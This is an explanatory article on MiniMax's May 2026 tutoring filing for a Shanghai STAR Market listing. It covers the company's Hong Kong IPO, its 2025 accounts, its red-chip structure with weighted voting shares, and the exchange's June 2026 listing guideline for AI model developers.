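# MiniMax's May 2026 filing for a Shanghai STAR Market listing and its path to a dual listing with Hong Kong

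## MiniMax, its Hong Kong listing and the kinds of Chinese share

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops large AI models and sells access to them. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. On 29 May 2026 it took the first formal step towards also listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. It would sell new shares there, priced in yuan. The plan is preliminary. Lin, in *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*, reported that the company warned any concrete proposal would need further approval from its board, regulators and, where applicable, shareholders.

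Hong Kong and mainland China have separate stock markets, each with its own currency, regulator and listing rules. A listing in one does not automatically give a company the right to trade its shares in the other, so MiniMax has to go through almost the whole listing process again in Shanghai.

### The company

MiniMax trains models that produce text, video, speech and music. Consumers pay for its apps: Hailuo AI, which generates video from written descriptions; Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, which let people converse with AI characters; and MiniMax Agent, which carries out office and coding tasks. Businesses and developers pay to use the models through the company's Open Platform. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the apps brought in 67.2% of revenue that year, and the platform and other business services brought in the rest. Customers outside mainland China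 accounted for 73% of revenue. The company also reported 236 million users by the end of 2025, but that total counts everyone it has ever served, so the number of active users must be lower. It had 415 full-time employees.

Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax with Yun Yeyi, is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He has a doctorate in AI from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and spent more than six years at SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, where he became a vice president. Yun, MiniMax's president, also came from SenseTime. The largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which held about 39.7 million shares, or 12.6% of the company, in April 2026. Alibaba is also a major supplier, and a December 2025 agreement allowed MiniMax to buy up to $115 million of cloud services from it in 2026. The game studio miHoYo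 held 5.7%. Alibaba and miHoYo each have an executive on MiniMax's board.

Published founding dates range from 2021 to 2022, probably because people count different events as the founding. The holding company dates from June 2021. The main Shanghai operating company registered in November 2021, according to DoNews' *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026). Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, gives December 2021, and TMTPost's *MiniMax Clears Hong Kong Listing Hearing* (2025) gives early 2022. On any of these dates, the company was less than five years old when it listed.

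In September 2025, American film companies including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California, alleging that its video service, Hailuo AI, copies their characters. MiniMax denies infringement, and its directors consider the claims without merit.

### The Hong Kong offering

MiniMax passed the Hong Kong exchange's listing hearing on 17 December 2025. It had also completed a filing with the mainland regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Mainland businesses must make this filing before they list offshore, including in Hong Kong.

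The offer opened on 31 December with 25,389,220 shares priced between HK$151 and HK$165 each. MiniMax initially set aside 5% for the Hong Kong public and 95% for the international offering. About half of the money raised came from cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before an offering opens and agree not to sell for a period, normally six months. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025) reported 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba, the Hong Kong fund manager Aspex, Eastspring, Mirae Asset and E Fund. KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and puts the cornerstone investors' combined commitment at HK$2.72 billion, about $349 million.

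Strong demand let MiniMax price the shares at HK$165, the top of the range, and enlarge the offer. It sold 29.2 million shares and raised HK$4.82 billion ($619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. That widely quoted figure excludes the over-allotment option, which let the underwriting banks call for up to 4,379,640 more shares at the same price in the weeks after the listing. The banks evidently used the full option. MiniMax's *Share Capital*, a chapter of the draft prospectus, lists 280,058,068 shares before the offering, and by April 2026 there were 313,635,308. The increase exactly matches the enlarged offer plus the full option. At HK$165 each, the whole offering therefore raised about HK$5.5 billion before costs.

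MiniMax planned to spend about 90% of the net proceeds on research and development over five years and the rest on working capital and general purposes, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

The shares opened at HK$235.40 on their first day of trading and closed at HK$345, more than double the offer price (RTHK, *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut*, 2026). The close valued the company at HK$106.7 billion (Wang, *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut*, 2026). The 29.2 million shares in the offering amounted to only about 9% of the company, and the cornerstone investors' money was enough to buy about 16.5 million of them, leaving roughly 4% of the company for other buyers. With so few shares available to trade, modest buying or selling moves the price a lot, which probably explains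 some of what followed.

The price peaked in March at HK$1,330, eight times the offering price, according to DoNews. The peak most likely came on 18 March, when etnet (2026) quoted the shares at HK$1,326 in the afternoon, up 28.4% on the day, before they closed at HK$1,238. By the end of May the price had fallen to HK$840. At that price MiniMax was worth roughly HK$263.5 billion ($33.6 billion), according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

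### The 2025 accounts

The business was small relative to that valuation. Revenue in 2025 was $79.0 million, so investors at the end of May were paying about 425 times the previous year's sales. They were paying for growth, as revenue had risen by 159% in a year and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, had risen from 12.2% to 25.4%. Lin reported that management said on an earnings call that yearly recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over twelve months, had passed $150 million in February 2026.

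MiniMax published two figures for its 2025 loss, $1,871.6 million and $250.9 million. The table shows how it got from one to the other.

| US$ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| **Reported net loss** | **465.2** | **1,871.6** |
| less fair-value loss on financial liabilities | 214.2 | 1,589.9 |
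| less share-based pay | 6.8 | 24.0 |
| less listing expenses | 0 | 6.9 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **244.2** | **250.9** |

Nearly all of the gap is the fair-value loss, which comes from the way MiniMax raised money while it was private. Its backers held convertible redeemable preferred shares. "Redeemable" means that the holders could, in certain circumstances, ask for their money back, so international accounting standards treat the shares as debt. The company has to restate that debt at its current value in every set of accounts, so its reported loss grew as investors valued it more highly. If an investor paid $10 for a preferred share and a later valuation made it worth $30, the company would appear to owe $20 more and would have to book that $20 as a loss.

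This item cost the company no cash, but it distorted the balance sheet. At the end of 2025 MiniMax had liabilities of $3.74 billion against assets of $1.09 billion, which made it deeply insolvent on paper, although it held $1.05 billion in cash, deposits and short-term investments. The listing removed the problem because every preferred share automatically became an ordinary share that day and moved from liabilities to equity. Apart from a last revaluation covering the first days of January 2026, those preferred shares cannot produce the same loss again.

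The adjusted loss is the better guide to how much money the business uses, though it makes the company look slightly better off than it is. It follows no accounting standard and leaves out share-based pay, which uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders. Even by this measure, MiniMax lost more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025. Research and development alone cost over three times revenue, and most of the increase on 2024 went on renting computing power to train models. The adjusted loss hardly grew while revenue more than doubled, partly because MiniMax cut its selling and distribution costs by 40%.

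### A-shares, H-shares and red chips

A-shares trade in yuan on the mainland exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. H-shares trade in Hong Kong dollars on the Hong Kong exchange, but the companies that issue them are incorporated under mainland law. Many large Chinese companies have both, which is usually called an A+H listing. Both kinds of share give the same claim on the company, but holders cannot freely convert one into the other, so their prices can differ. The A-share is usually more expensive.

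Mainland regulators define a red-chip company as one incorporated outside the mainland, often in the Cayman Islands, whose main business is on the mainland. Founders of Chinese technology companies have long favoured this structure because foreign venture funds know Cayman law and because it simplifies listing in New York or Hong Kong. A red-chip company's Hong Kong shares are not H-shares, though newspapers may call them that.

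The STAR Market opened in 2019 as a Chinese counterpart to the Nasdaq. Until then, a company generally needed a record of profits to list on the mainland, and the CSRC itself decided which companies could sell shares. The new board admitted loss-making companies, companies with unequal voting rights and red-chip companies, each under extra conditions. It also divided the approval process between the Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) and the CSRC. The SSE receives the application, sends the company and its bank rounds of written questions, and puts the case before a listing committee. If the exchange approves, the CSRC checks the exchange's work and decides whether to register the offering. The company may not sell any shares until the CSRC registers the offering. The CSRC also writes the main rules, and its local offices supervise the preparatory stage that MiniMax entered in May.

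### A Cayman company with two classes of share

The listed company, MiniMax Group Inc., has its registered office in Grand Cayman. It was still a Cayman Islands company in late August 2026, three months after the Shanghai filing, according to the cover of its shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Its head office and main operating company are in Shanghai, so it fits the description of a red chip even though most of its revenue comes from abroad.

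"A+H" is therefore a loose label for what MiniMax is planning, though it is accurate for Zhipu, a rival that listed in Hong Kong one day earlier and is also preparing a STAR Market listing. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* gives Zhipu's formal name as Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock, and a joint stock company is the mainland legal form that issues H-shares. Zhipu can add A-shares under the ordinary rules for mainland companies, but MiniMax has to meet the separate conditions for offshore companies unless it first moves its legal home. MiniMax's May announcement used the term "RMB shares", meaning shares in renminbi, China's currency.

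MiniMax also has two classes of share. Its Class A shares, which are not A-shares despite the name, trade in Hong Kong and carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, do not trade, and belong only to Yan and Yun. This weighted voting rights structure lets founders sell most of a company and keep control of it. In April 2026 Yan held 25.2% of the shares and 71.5% of the votes, and Yun held 3.5% of the shares and 7.1% of the votes. The company has since issued more Class A shares. Its monthly return for October, *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), lists 271,377,649 Class A and 81,102,534 Class B shares, so the Class B shares made up 23% of the total and carried about 75% of the votes.

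Under Hong Kong's rules, the founders' Class B shares carry only one vote each, like other shares, when shareholders vote on changing the company's constitution or the rights of a class of shares, choosing independent directors and auditors, or winding up the company. If a Shanghai listing required MiniMax to amend its constitution, Yan would have less than a quarter of the votes and would need the support of other shareholders. A founder's Class B shares lose their extra votes if the founder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares to someone else.

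The Hong Kong exchange marks such companies in their shares' short names. MiniMax began as "MINIMAX-WP". The W stands for weighted voting rights, and HKEX's *Detailed Changes to List of VCM Securities* (2026), a June notice, shows MiniMax with a W and Zhipu without one. The P stood for "Pre-Commercial Company". MiniMax had listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a route for specialist technology companies, which puts those with yearly revenue below HK$250 million in this category. MiniMax's revenue was about HK$238 million in 2024, the latest full year available when it listed, and rose to about HK$615 million in 2025.

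The company applied for the change after publishing its 2025 results, and on 13 March 2026 it announced the exchange's consent in *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*. The shares have traded as "MINIMAX-W" since 18 March, when the price reached HK$1,326. The new status also reset the lock-ups, the periods in which insiders may not sell. The lock-ups on two early investors, miHoYo and the venture capital firm IDG, now ran to 8 July 2026, although both had given further voluntary undertakings. Yan, Yun and the two other executive directors may not sell until after 8 January 2027.

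## The filing of 29 May 2026 and what tutoring involves

MiniMax signed a tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities, a large mainland investment bank, on Friday 29 May 2026. Tutoring is the preparation a company must complete with its bank before applying for a mainland listing. CITIC filed the agreement with the CSRC's Shanghai office, which accepted it the same day, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), a 21st Century Business Herald story on the financial portal Eastmoney. The filing began a period of teaching and inspection but did not oblige MiniMax to sell any shares.

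### From the agreement to the announcement

China Daily reported that the CSRC made the agreement public on Saturday 30 May. 东方财富网's *大模型MiniMax更新A股上市进展，为辅导验收做准备* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily story, gives 30 May as the filing date, probably because the record appeared on the regulator's website that day. The record classes MiniMax as a software and information technology company planning an initial public offering. The offering would be "initial" because MiniMax, which already trades in Hong Kong, has never sold shares on the mainland.

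Zhang wrote in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing after shares surge* that the mainland exchange was still unconfirmed, though most people expected the STAR Market. MiniMax named the STAR Market in an announcement to the Hong Kong exchange on the evening of Sunday 31 May, so investors had the news before trading resumed on Monday. The shares fell almost 16% that day, according to Yicai's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*.

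The board had resolved only to explore a preliminary proposal to issue yuan shares, so the announcement was much more tentative than the headlines about it. DoNews reported that this exploration could involve signing agreements with professional advisers and consulting securities regulators. MiniMax said it had been assessing its options in the capital markets, including the STAR Market, since the Hong Kong listing. It had already hired advisers to work out whether it met the STAR Market's conditions.

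MiniMax gave no offer size or timetable, and it warned that the proposal might change or not go ahead. Any share issue would depend on market conditions as well as further approvals from its board, shareholders and regulators, as Wang and Woo reported for Reuters. By contrast, Zhipu's board voted on 1 June to issue A-shares and raise up to 15 billion yuan. MiniMax had still not announced a size or timetable by mid-October.

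The shareholder vote is probably the easiest of these approvals to get. Yan's shares should carry their full ten votes each in a vote on issuing new shares, so he could approve the issue alone unless the listing also required changing the company's constitution.

### How tutoring works

The main rule on tutoring is the CSRC's *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定* (2021), or "Provisions on the Supervision of Tutoring for Initial Public Offerings and Listings". The CSRC explained in its drafting note that it wrote the rule to standardize supervision, which each of its local offices had previously handled in its own way. It reissued the rule on 15 March 2024 through *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024), effective the same day. The details below follow the 2021 version, and the reissue may have changed some of them.

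Tutoring includes a course for directors, supervisors and senior managers on the law governing share offerings and the conduct of listed companies. It also covers what they will have to disclose and what happens to the commitments they make to investors. The training normally extends to controlling shareholders and anyone with 5% or more of the shares. Based on April holdings, that would include Alibaba and miHoYo as well as Yan.

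The bank also has to examine the company and get it to fix any problems. It begins with due diligence, checking the company's ownership, contracts, accounts and legal compliance against the evidence. Under the 2021 rule, tutoring should leave the company with the governance, basic accounting and internal controls of a listed company. Internal controls are routines that catch errors and abuse, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. The company should also understand how the mainland's stock market boards differ, so that it applies to a suitable one.

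CITIC must assign at least two sponsor representatives to this work, who are bankers personally qualified to recommend companies for listing. CITIC has a reason to be thorough, since a sponsor is responsible for the documents in the later application. But its client wants to list, which is one reason a public authority checks the work.

That authority is normally the CSRC office where the company is located. For an offshore company like MiniMax, the 2021 rule bases the choice of office on its mainland operations, such as its main place of business. MiniMax therefore falls under the Shanghai office.

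Tutoring normally lasts at least three months but has no fixed end. The bank files a progress report after each quarter, and the CSRC publishes it. Once the bank considers the company ready, it applies to the local office for tutoring acceptance, the check that ends this stage. Officials review the bank's records and may visit the company or interview its staff. They also test directors and managers on securities law. The office has 20 working days to complete the check, not counting time the bank spends correcting problems. The company then has 12 months to submit its listing application. If it misses the deadline, it has to repeat tutoring and acceptance.

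At acceptance, the local office assesses what the bank did and how well it worked. The 2021 rule expressly excludes any substantive decision on whether the company meets the listing conditions. The Shanghai Stock Exchange considers that question only after the company applies, so MiniMax could pass acceptance and still fail the exchange's review.

### CITIC's two progress reports

CITIC published its second progress report on 15 October 2026, and several Chinese news outlets described its contents. The report covers 10 July to 13 October, so the first presumably covered the six weeks or so between the filing and 9 July.

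During the second period, CITIC carried out full due diligence, held classes and kept in regular contact with the company and the other advisers, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案报告* (2026), a Jiemian News story. It also urged MiniMax to settle its business goals and make a workable plan for spending the money it would raise. CITIC listed this as completed work, but that does not mean MiniMax had finished the plan. The plan matters for the timetable because a company needs to know what it will spend the money on before it can justify the size of an offering. MiniMax's plan for its Hong Kong proceeds does not determine how it would spend the money from a Shanghai listing.

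CITIC found one shortcoming. MiniMax had set up a governance structure and internal management rules but could carry them out better. CITIC undertook to keep reviewing the company's governance in light of the due diligence, propose corrections and press MiniMax to follow its controls strictly. The criticism is mild and general, and the press accounts mention no specific fault. This is slightly reassuring, but it is not strong evidence that the company has no serious problems, since a bank has little reason to describe its client's problems in detail in a public report.

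For the next period, CITIC planned to work with the law firm Commerce and Finance (通商) and the accounting firm EY to raise the standard of MiniMax's operations and prepare for tutoring acceptance. The 21st Century Business Herald, in a story on 东方财富网, concluded from the mention of acceptance that tutoring had entered its second half.

That reading is plausible, but the report doesn't fully support it. The due diligence and classes were well under way, and acceptance is the natural next step. But tutoring has no set length, so it has no halfway point, and CITIC gave no date for requesting acceptance. Preparing for the check is also different from applying for it. Zhipu had gone further by 17 June, when the CSRC's website showed its status as "tutoring acceptance". CITIC still described MiniMax's governance as work in progress four months later.

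By early December, MiniMax had completed more than six months of tutoring, about twice the normal minimum, so the minimum period no longer delays it. No third progress report or change of status had appeared by then, though the report is not due until after the quarter ends on 31 December. CITIC will publish it in mid-January 2027 if it keeps to its previous schedule and does not apply for acceptance first.

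## The June 2026 rule for AI model companies and the standards MiniMax must meet

Once MiniMax applies, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) will decide whether it qualifies for the STAR Market by checking its market value and accounts against fixed minimums and assessing its technology. On 17 June 2026, nineteen days after MiniMax's tutoring filing, the SSE issued a guideline that lets developers of large AI models list with little or no revenue.

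MiniMax may not need the June 2026 rule. Its 2025 revenue was high enough for one of the older standards, and as a Cayman company with two classes of shares, it also comes under separate rules. Those rules depend heavily on market value, and MiniMax's market value fell by three-quarters between late May and mid-October.

### The five ordinary standards

A mainland company with one class of share must meet at least one of five standards. The table compares MiniMax's results with the thresholds in the STAR Market's 2019 listing rules. Expected market value is the number of shares after the offering multiplied by the issue price, according to a guide to the rules by the law firm Guantao.

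| Standard | Minimum expected market value (yuan) | Other requirements | MiniMax on its 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | Profits in both of the last two years, totalling 50 million yuan; or a profit in the last year and revenue of 100 million yuan | Fails, because it makes a loss |
| Second | 1.5 billion | Revenue of 200 million yuan in the last year; research and development worth at least 15% of revenue over three years | Meets |
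| Third | 2 billion | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year; 100 million yuan of net cash from operations over three years | Almost certainly fails on cash |
| Fourth | 3 billion | Revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year | Meets |
| Fifth | 4 billion | No minimum revenue; a business or product that needs state approval, a large market and interim results | Depends on the exchange's judgement |

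Under the fifth standard, drug companies also need at least one core product cleared for phase II clinical trials, the stage that first tests whether a drug works. Companies in other fields need a clear technical advantage.

The SSE has revised its listing rules several times since 2019, but these thresholds appear unchanged. The SSE's English summary, *Offering Requirements*, gives the same figures. The April 2025 revision dealt with corporate governance, according to the SSE's *《上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则（2025年4月修订）》修订说明* (2025). In June 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reported the same 4 billion yuan minimum for the fifth standard.

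MiniMax's 2025 revenue was $79.0 million, or roughly 560 million yuan, nearly double the fourth standard's minimum. The company also easily passes the second standard's research test, having spent about four times its revenue on research and development across 2024 and 2025. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). Both companies therefore meet the fourth standard's revenue minimum, although the newspaper presented them as natural users of the fifth standard.

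Whichever standard a company uses, the SSE's summary says it must have three years of continuous operation, no change of controller in the last two years, and a clean audit opinion on both its accounts and its internal controls. The internal controls requirement makes CITIC's mild criticism of MiniMax's governance more significant, because weak controls could delay an application that meets every financial threshold. An applicant must also be free of unfair dealings with related parties and major disputes over its core technology, so the exchange will probably ask about MiniMax's cloud purchases from its shareholder Alibaba and the Hollywood studios' copyright lawsuit.

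MiniMax must also qualify as a science and technology business. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板企业发行上市申报及推荐暂行规定（2024年4月修订）* (2024) lists AI among the eligible fields. The CSRC's numerical tests, in a 2024 draft amendment, cover research spending, the share of staff working in research, patents and revenue growth. Software companies need no minimum number of patents if they spend at least 10% of revenue on research. Red-chip companies already listed abroad are exempt from the growth test, though MiniMax would also pass it.

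### From drug developers to AI models

The fifth standard dates from the STAR Market's opening in 2019. All 20 companies that had used it by mid-2025 developed new drugs, 21st Century Business Herald reported. The standard suited them because a drug can take years to earn any revenue, and regulators decide at each stage whether trials may continue. The exchange could use those decisions as evidence of progress and not rely only on its own judgment of the science.

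By early 2025 the route had largely fallen out of use. The CSRC had restated its support for unprofitable technology companies in June 2024, and in March 2025 it promised to resume using the fifth standard "steadily". The main change came on 18 June 2025, when CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the "1+6" reforms at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. The "1" was the growth tier, a new section of the STAR Market for companies that are not yet profitable. The reforms also reopened the fifth standard and extended it to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft.

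The first three newly approved companies joined the growth tier on 28 October 2025, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Two were in biomedicine and one in semiconductors. The reforms also let companies have their documents checked before they formally apply, which helps them protect sensitive technology. The memory-chip maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree both used this preliminary review, according to China Securities Journal (2026).

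AI companies were therefore eligible in principle a year before the guideline appeared. Zhang Xiaoyi, an SSE deputy general manager, said so on 18 May 2026, as reported in Securities Times' *SSE* (2026). But nobody had defined "interim results" for an AI model. The Shanghai Stock Exchange had already defined them for rocket companies in its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号*, which requires a company to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology.

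Wu announced the extension to large AI models at the next Lujiazui Forum, on 17 June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The SSE issued the detailed rule, Guideline No. 10, the same day, and it took effect immediately.

### What Guideline No. 10 requires

The guideline covers companies whose main business is developing large AI models themselves, providing them as a service or building applications on them. It applies to both general-purpose and single-industry models. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's full text, *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, has 15 articles and four core requirements.

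To meet the technical advantage standard, the company must keep doing original research, achieve breakthroughs in key technologies and have a clear technical lead with major results, or lead a national AI project. It must support its case with evidence such as its models' size, abilities, safety and reliability, its handling of data, and the models' rankings in major Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year. Progress on AI agents and on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, also counts.

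MiniMax would probably point to M3, the model it released around the time of the filing. Shanghai Securities News reported that M3 ranked among the world's best on several measures in outside evaluations. The newspaper also mentioned the company's own sparse attention design, which saves computing power by having the model process only selected parts of a long text. But AI rankings change quickly, so a result from June 2026 will carry less weight the longer MiniMax takes to apply.

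**Interim results.** When the company applies, it must have released at least one model product that customers use on a large scale, with no serious technical problems since. Evidence includes user numbers at the end of the accounting period, recent model usage, download rankings and examples of real business use.

This is probably the easiest test for MiniMax, which has several products on sale and earns most of its revenue from consumer apps. Its 236 million cumulative users would not help much, since the exchange is more likely to consider how many people were still using the products at the end of the period.

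**State approvals.** The company must have the approvals, assessments and registrations that Chinese law requires before it offers its models to the public or sells them. The fifth standard has always included a condition about state approval, but clearance to operate a chatbot is weaker evidence of scientific progress than approval for a drug trial, because it mainly shows that the service complies with the law.

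MiniMax needs a clear target market with large existing or potential demand, a strong competitive position and good prospects for growth. Its revenue grew 159% in 2025, which supports its case, although fast growth is easier from a small base.

The guideline also requires a company to rank near the top of its industry and have a definite plan for making money from its models. The company must comply with the rules on national security, data, privacy, intellectual property and content. If it has business abroad, it must also follow the rules on exporting technology and sending data across borders. This condition could be demanding for MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad.

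The Shanghai Stock Exchange will also consider whether experienced professional investors have bought shares, according to its drafting note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*. A draft of the 2019 rules required investment by well-known institutions under the fifth standard, but the exchange dropped that requirement from the final version. MiniMax should do well on this point, given Alibaba's stake and the cornerstone investors in its Hong Kong offering.

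Few of these conditions are numerical. It is easy to tell whether a rocket has reached orbit, but the SSE has to decide what "large scale" and "clear advantage" mean for an AI model. This discretion lets it favour companies it considers important and makes the result harder to predict for everyone else.

### Which rules apply to MiniMax

Guideline No. 10 applies only to companies that choose the fifth ordinary standard. It does not mention red-chip companies or unequal voting rights, which the listing rules deal with separately. If MiniMax stays a Cayman company, it will most likely apply under the rules for red-chip companies already listed abroad and face a further test because it has two classes of shares.

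The red-chip rules began in 2018 as a State Council pilot to bring innovative offshore companies to the mainland market. AI companies were eligible from the start, as the CSRC confirmed when it later widened the pilot to more fields. A company already listed abroad originally needed a market value of at least 200 billion yuan, according to Shine's *China gives further support for innovative companies in fund-raising*. Only a handful of very large companies could meet that threshold.

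In April 2020 the CSRC added a second option with a market capitalization threshold of 20 billion yuan. Caixin's *China Cuts Market Cap Requirement for CDR Issuers* (2020) lists its conditions as self-developed, world-leading technology, a strong capacity for innovation and an advantage over competitors. Mok (2020), in *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Announcement on Arrangements Relevant to the Domestic Listing*, noted that the change covered both ordinary shares and depositary receipts (certificates representing shares held offshore).

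A company with weighted voting rights needs an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion yuan with revenue of at least 500 million yuan in the last year. The listing rules also cap its special shares at ten votes each, the limit MiniMax uses. The holders must be directors who together own at least 10% of the company, and Yan and Yun own well over that.

The voting rights test adds no financial hurdle for MiniMax, because any company worth the 20 billion yuan required of an overseas-listed red chip also meets the test's 10 billion yuan threshold. The table compares MiniMax's market value with each threshold, both when it filed for tutoring and in mid-October.

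| Test | Minimum value (yuan) | 29 May 2026: about 228 billion yuan | 16 October 2026: about 56 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chip listed abroad, on size alone | 200 billion | Met | Not met |
| Red chip listed abroad, with leading technology | 20 billion | Value met | Value met |
| Weighted voting rights, on size alone | 10 billion | Met | Met |
| Weighted voting rights, with revenue of 500 million yuan | 5 billion | Met | Met |

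At its share price on 29 May, MiniMax qualified on size alone and would not have needed to prove that its technology was world-leading. On 1 June its shares fell almost 16%, reducing its market value to roughly 192 billion yuan, below the 200 billion yuan threshold.

By 16 October, MiniMax's market value had fallen to about HK$65 billion, or 56 billion yuan. Based on the number of shares at the end of October, the share price would have to rise from its 16 October level of about HK$184 to about HK$660 for the company to be worth 200 billion yuan again. It would have to fall another 64%, to about HK$66, for the company's value to drop below 20 billion yuan.

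The fall therefore does not shut MiniMax out of the STAR Market, but the company can no longer rely on its size to qualify, as it could have in May. It must instead persuade the SSE and the CSRC that it has world-leading technology and an advantage over its competitors. Guideline No. 10 may matter even if it does not formally apply, since the exchange would probably look at similar evidence, such as evaluation rankings and industry position.

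The result could also depend on which dates regulators use. Unlike a single day's price, an average over several months would give some weight to the summer's higher prices. This could matter for the 200 billion yuan test if the shares recovered strongly, but it makes little difference to the lower threshold, which MiniMax exceeded on both dates.

MiniMax could avoid the red-chip rules by moving its legal home to the mainland. It would then have to pass the weighted voting test, which its revenue and October market value satisfy, unless the founders also gave up their extra votes. In that case, it would have to meet one of the five ordinary standards instead. The move would require reorganizing a company whose shares already trade in Hong Kong, and MiniMax has announced no such plan.

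Staying offshore also means MiniMax would not have to completely redo its accounts under Chinese standards. China Securities Regulatory Commission's *公开发行证券的公司信息披露编报规则第 24 号* (2019) lets a red-chip company keep using international accounting standards if it also shows how its figures would differ under Chinese ones. In June 2020 the SSE also set out how it treats special agreements with early investors in red-chip applicants, according to Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange Releases Notice On Matters Concerning Red-chip Companies Applying For* (2020). MiniMax has less to resolve here than many private companies, because its redeemable preferred shares became ordinary shares when it listed in Hong Kong.

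### Offshore companies that have gone first

MiniMax would not be the first offshore company to sell yuan shares in Shanghai. China Resources Microelectronics, a chipmaker with no other listing at the time, was the first red chip to sell ordinary shares on the STAR Market. It was still the only one by May 2020, according to Han Kun Law Offices.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, is a closer match. It was a Cayman company already listed in Hong Kong when it sold yuan shares on the STAR Market in July 2020. BeiGene, a cancer drug developer, was also a Cayman company and still making losses when it sold yuan shares there in December 2021. Its shares already traded in New York and Hong Kong.

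The scooter maker Ninebot sold Chinese depositary receipts instead of yuan shares in October 2020. 杨 (2021), in *联想旷视拟科创板上市 红筹企业回A青睐CDR*, reported that the computer maker Lenovo and the AI company Megvii planned to do the same. Megvii, like MiniMax, had signed a tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities. Lenovo withdrew its application in October 2021, days after the exchange accepted it. MiniMax has said it is considering yuan shares, so it appears to prefer the approach SMIC and BeiGene took.

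None of these companies is an exact precedent for MiniMax, which is incorporated offshore, listed abroad and unprofitable, and has unequal voting rights. Ninebot had unequal voting rights but no earlier listing abroad, while SMIC and BeiGene were listed abroad but gave every share the same vote. The rules permit each feature, but the exchange is likely to ask more questions because MiniMax combines them.

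Such companies also remain rare. By 21 July 2026 the STAR Market had 611 listed companies, of which eight were red chips and ten had special voting rights, according to China Securities Journal (2026). A banker quoted by Huanqiu in June 2025 called the route to an A-share listing mature for mainland companies with H-shares, and said red-chip companies had made only some attempts, all of them in Shanghai. This gives Zhipu, a mainland company with H-shares, an advantage over MiniMax, a red chip, in seeking an A-share listing.

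### Should unprofitable AI companies be able to list?

The SSE justifies the guideline by arguing that model developers need very large sums for research, computing power and specialist staff before their products can pay for them. The exchange said in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set of* (2026) that Chinese developers had reached a critical stage of commercialization and urgently needed the capital market. Tian Yun, an economist interviewed by Global Times, expected the change to give developers stable, long-term funding and to direct private money towards a technology the state considers strategic.

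Bankers told Shanghai Securities News that if the mainland market required profits or steady revenue, developers would have to sacrifice advanced research for short-term profit or give up on raising money at home. Bankers earn fees from listings, so they benefit from wider access. They also overstate the problem, because the second and fourth standards already admit loss-making companies with 200 or 300 million yuan of revenue. The guideline mainly helps younger developers that have less revenue than that.

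AI developers can also raise money without listing on a stock market. 21st Century Business Herald reported that DeepSeek, an unlisted Chinese developer, raised more than 50 billion yuan from its founder and outside investors in June 2026. That was about ten times what MiniMax raised in its Hong Kong offering. Few developers could raise that much privately, though, and a listing also lets ordinary investors share in any gains.

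The main objection is that investors would share in the losses too. When a company has no profits, they have little to base a valuation on, so the price depends on guesses about a distant future. MiniMax's own shares show how far those guesses can move. A company may also run out of money before its technology makes a profit, or fall behind a competitor after investors have bought its shares because it was ahead. Listing standards that rely on judgement add to the danger, because buyers may take the exchange's approval as a sign of quality.

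Guideline No. 10 requires a company to warn investors in its application that its research may fail or its products may sell less than expected. The company may not list if weak commercial prospects threaten its ability to stay in business. Its sponsor must check its claims about technology, market size and state approvals, which investors could not easily test themselves, and give a clear opinion on each.

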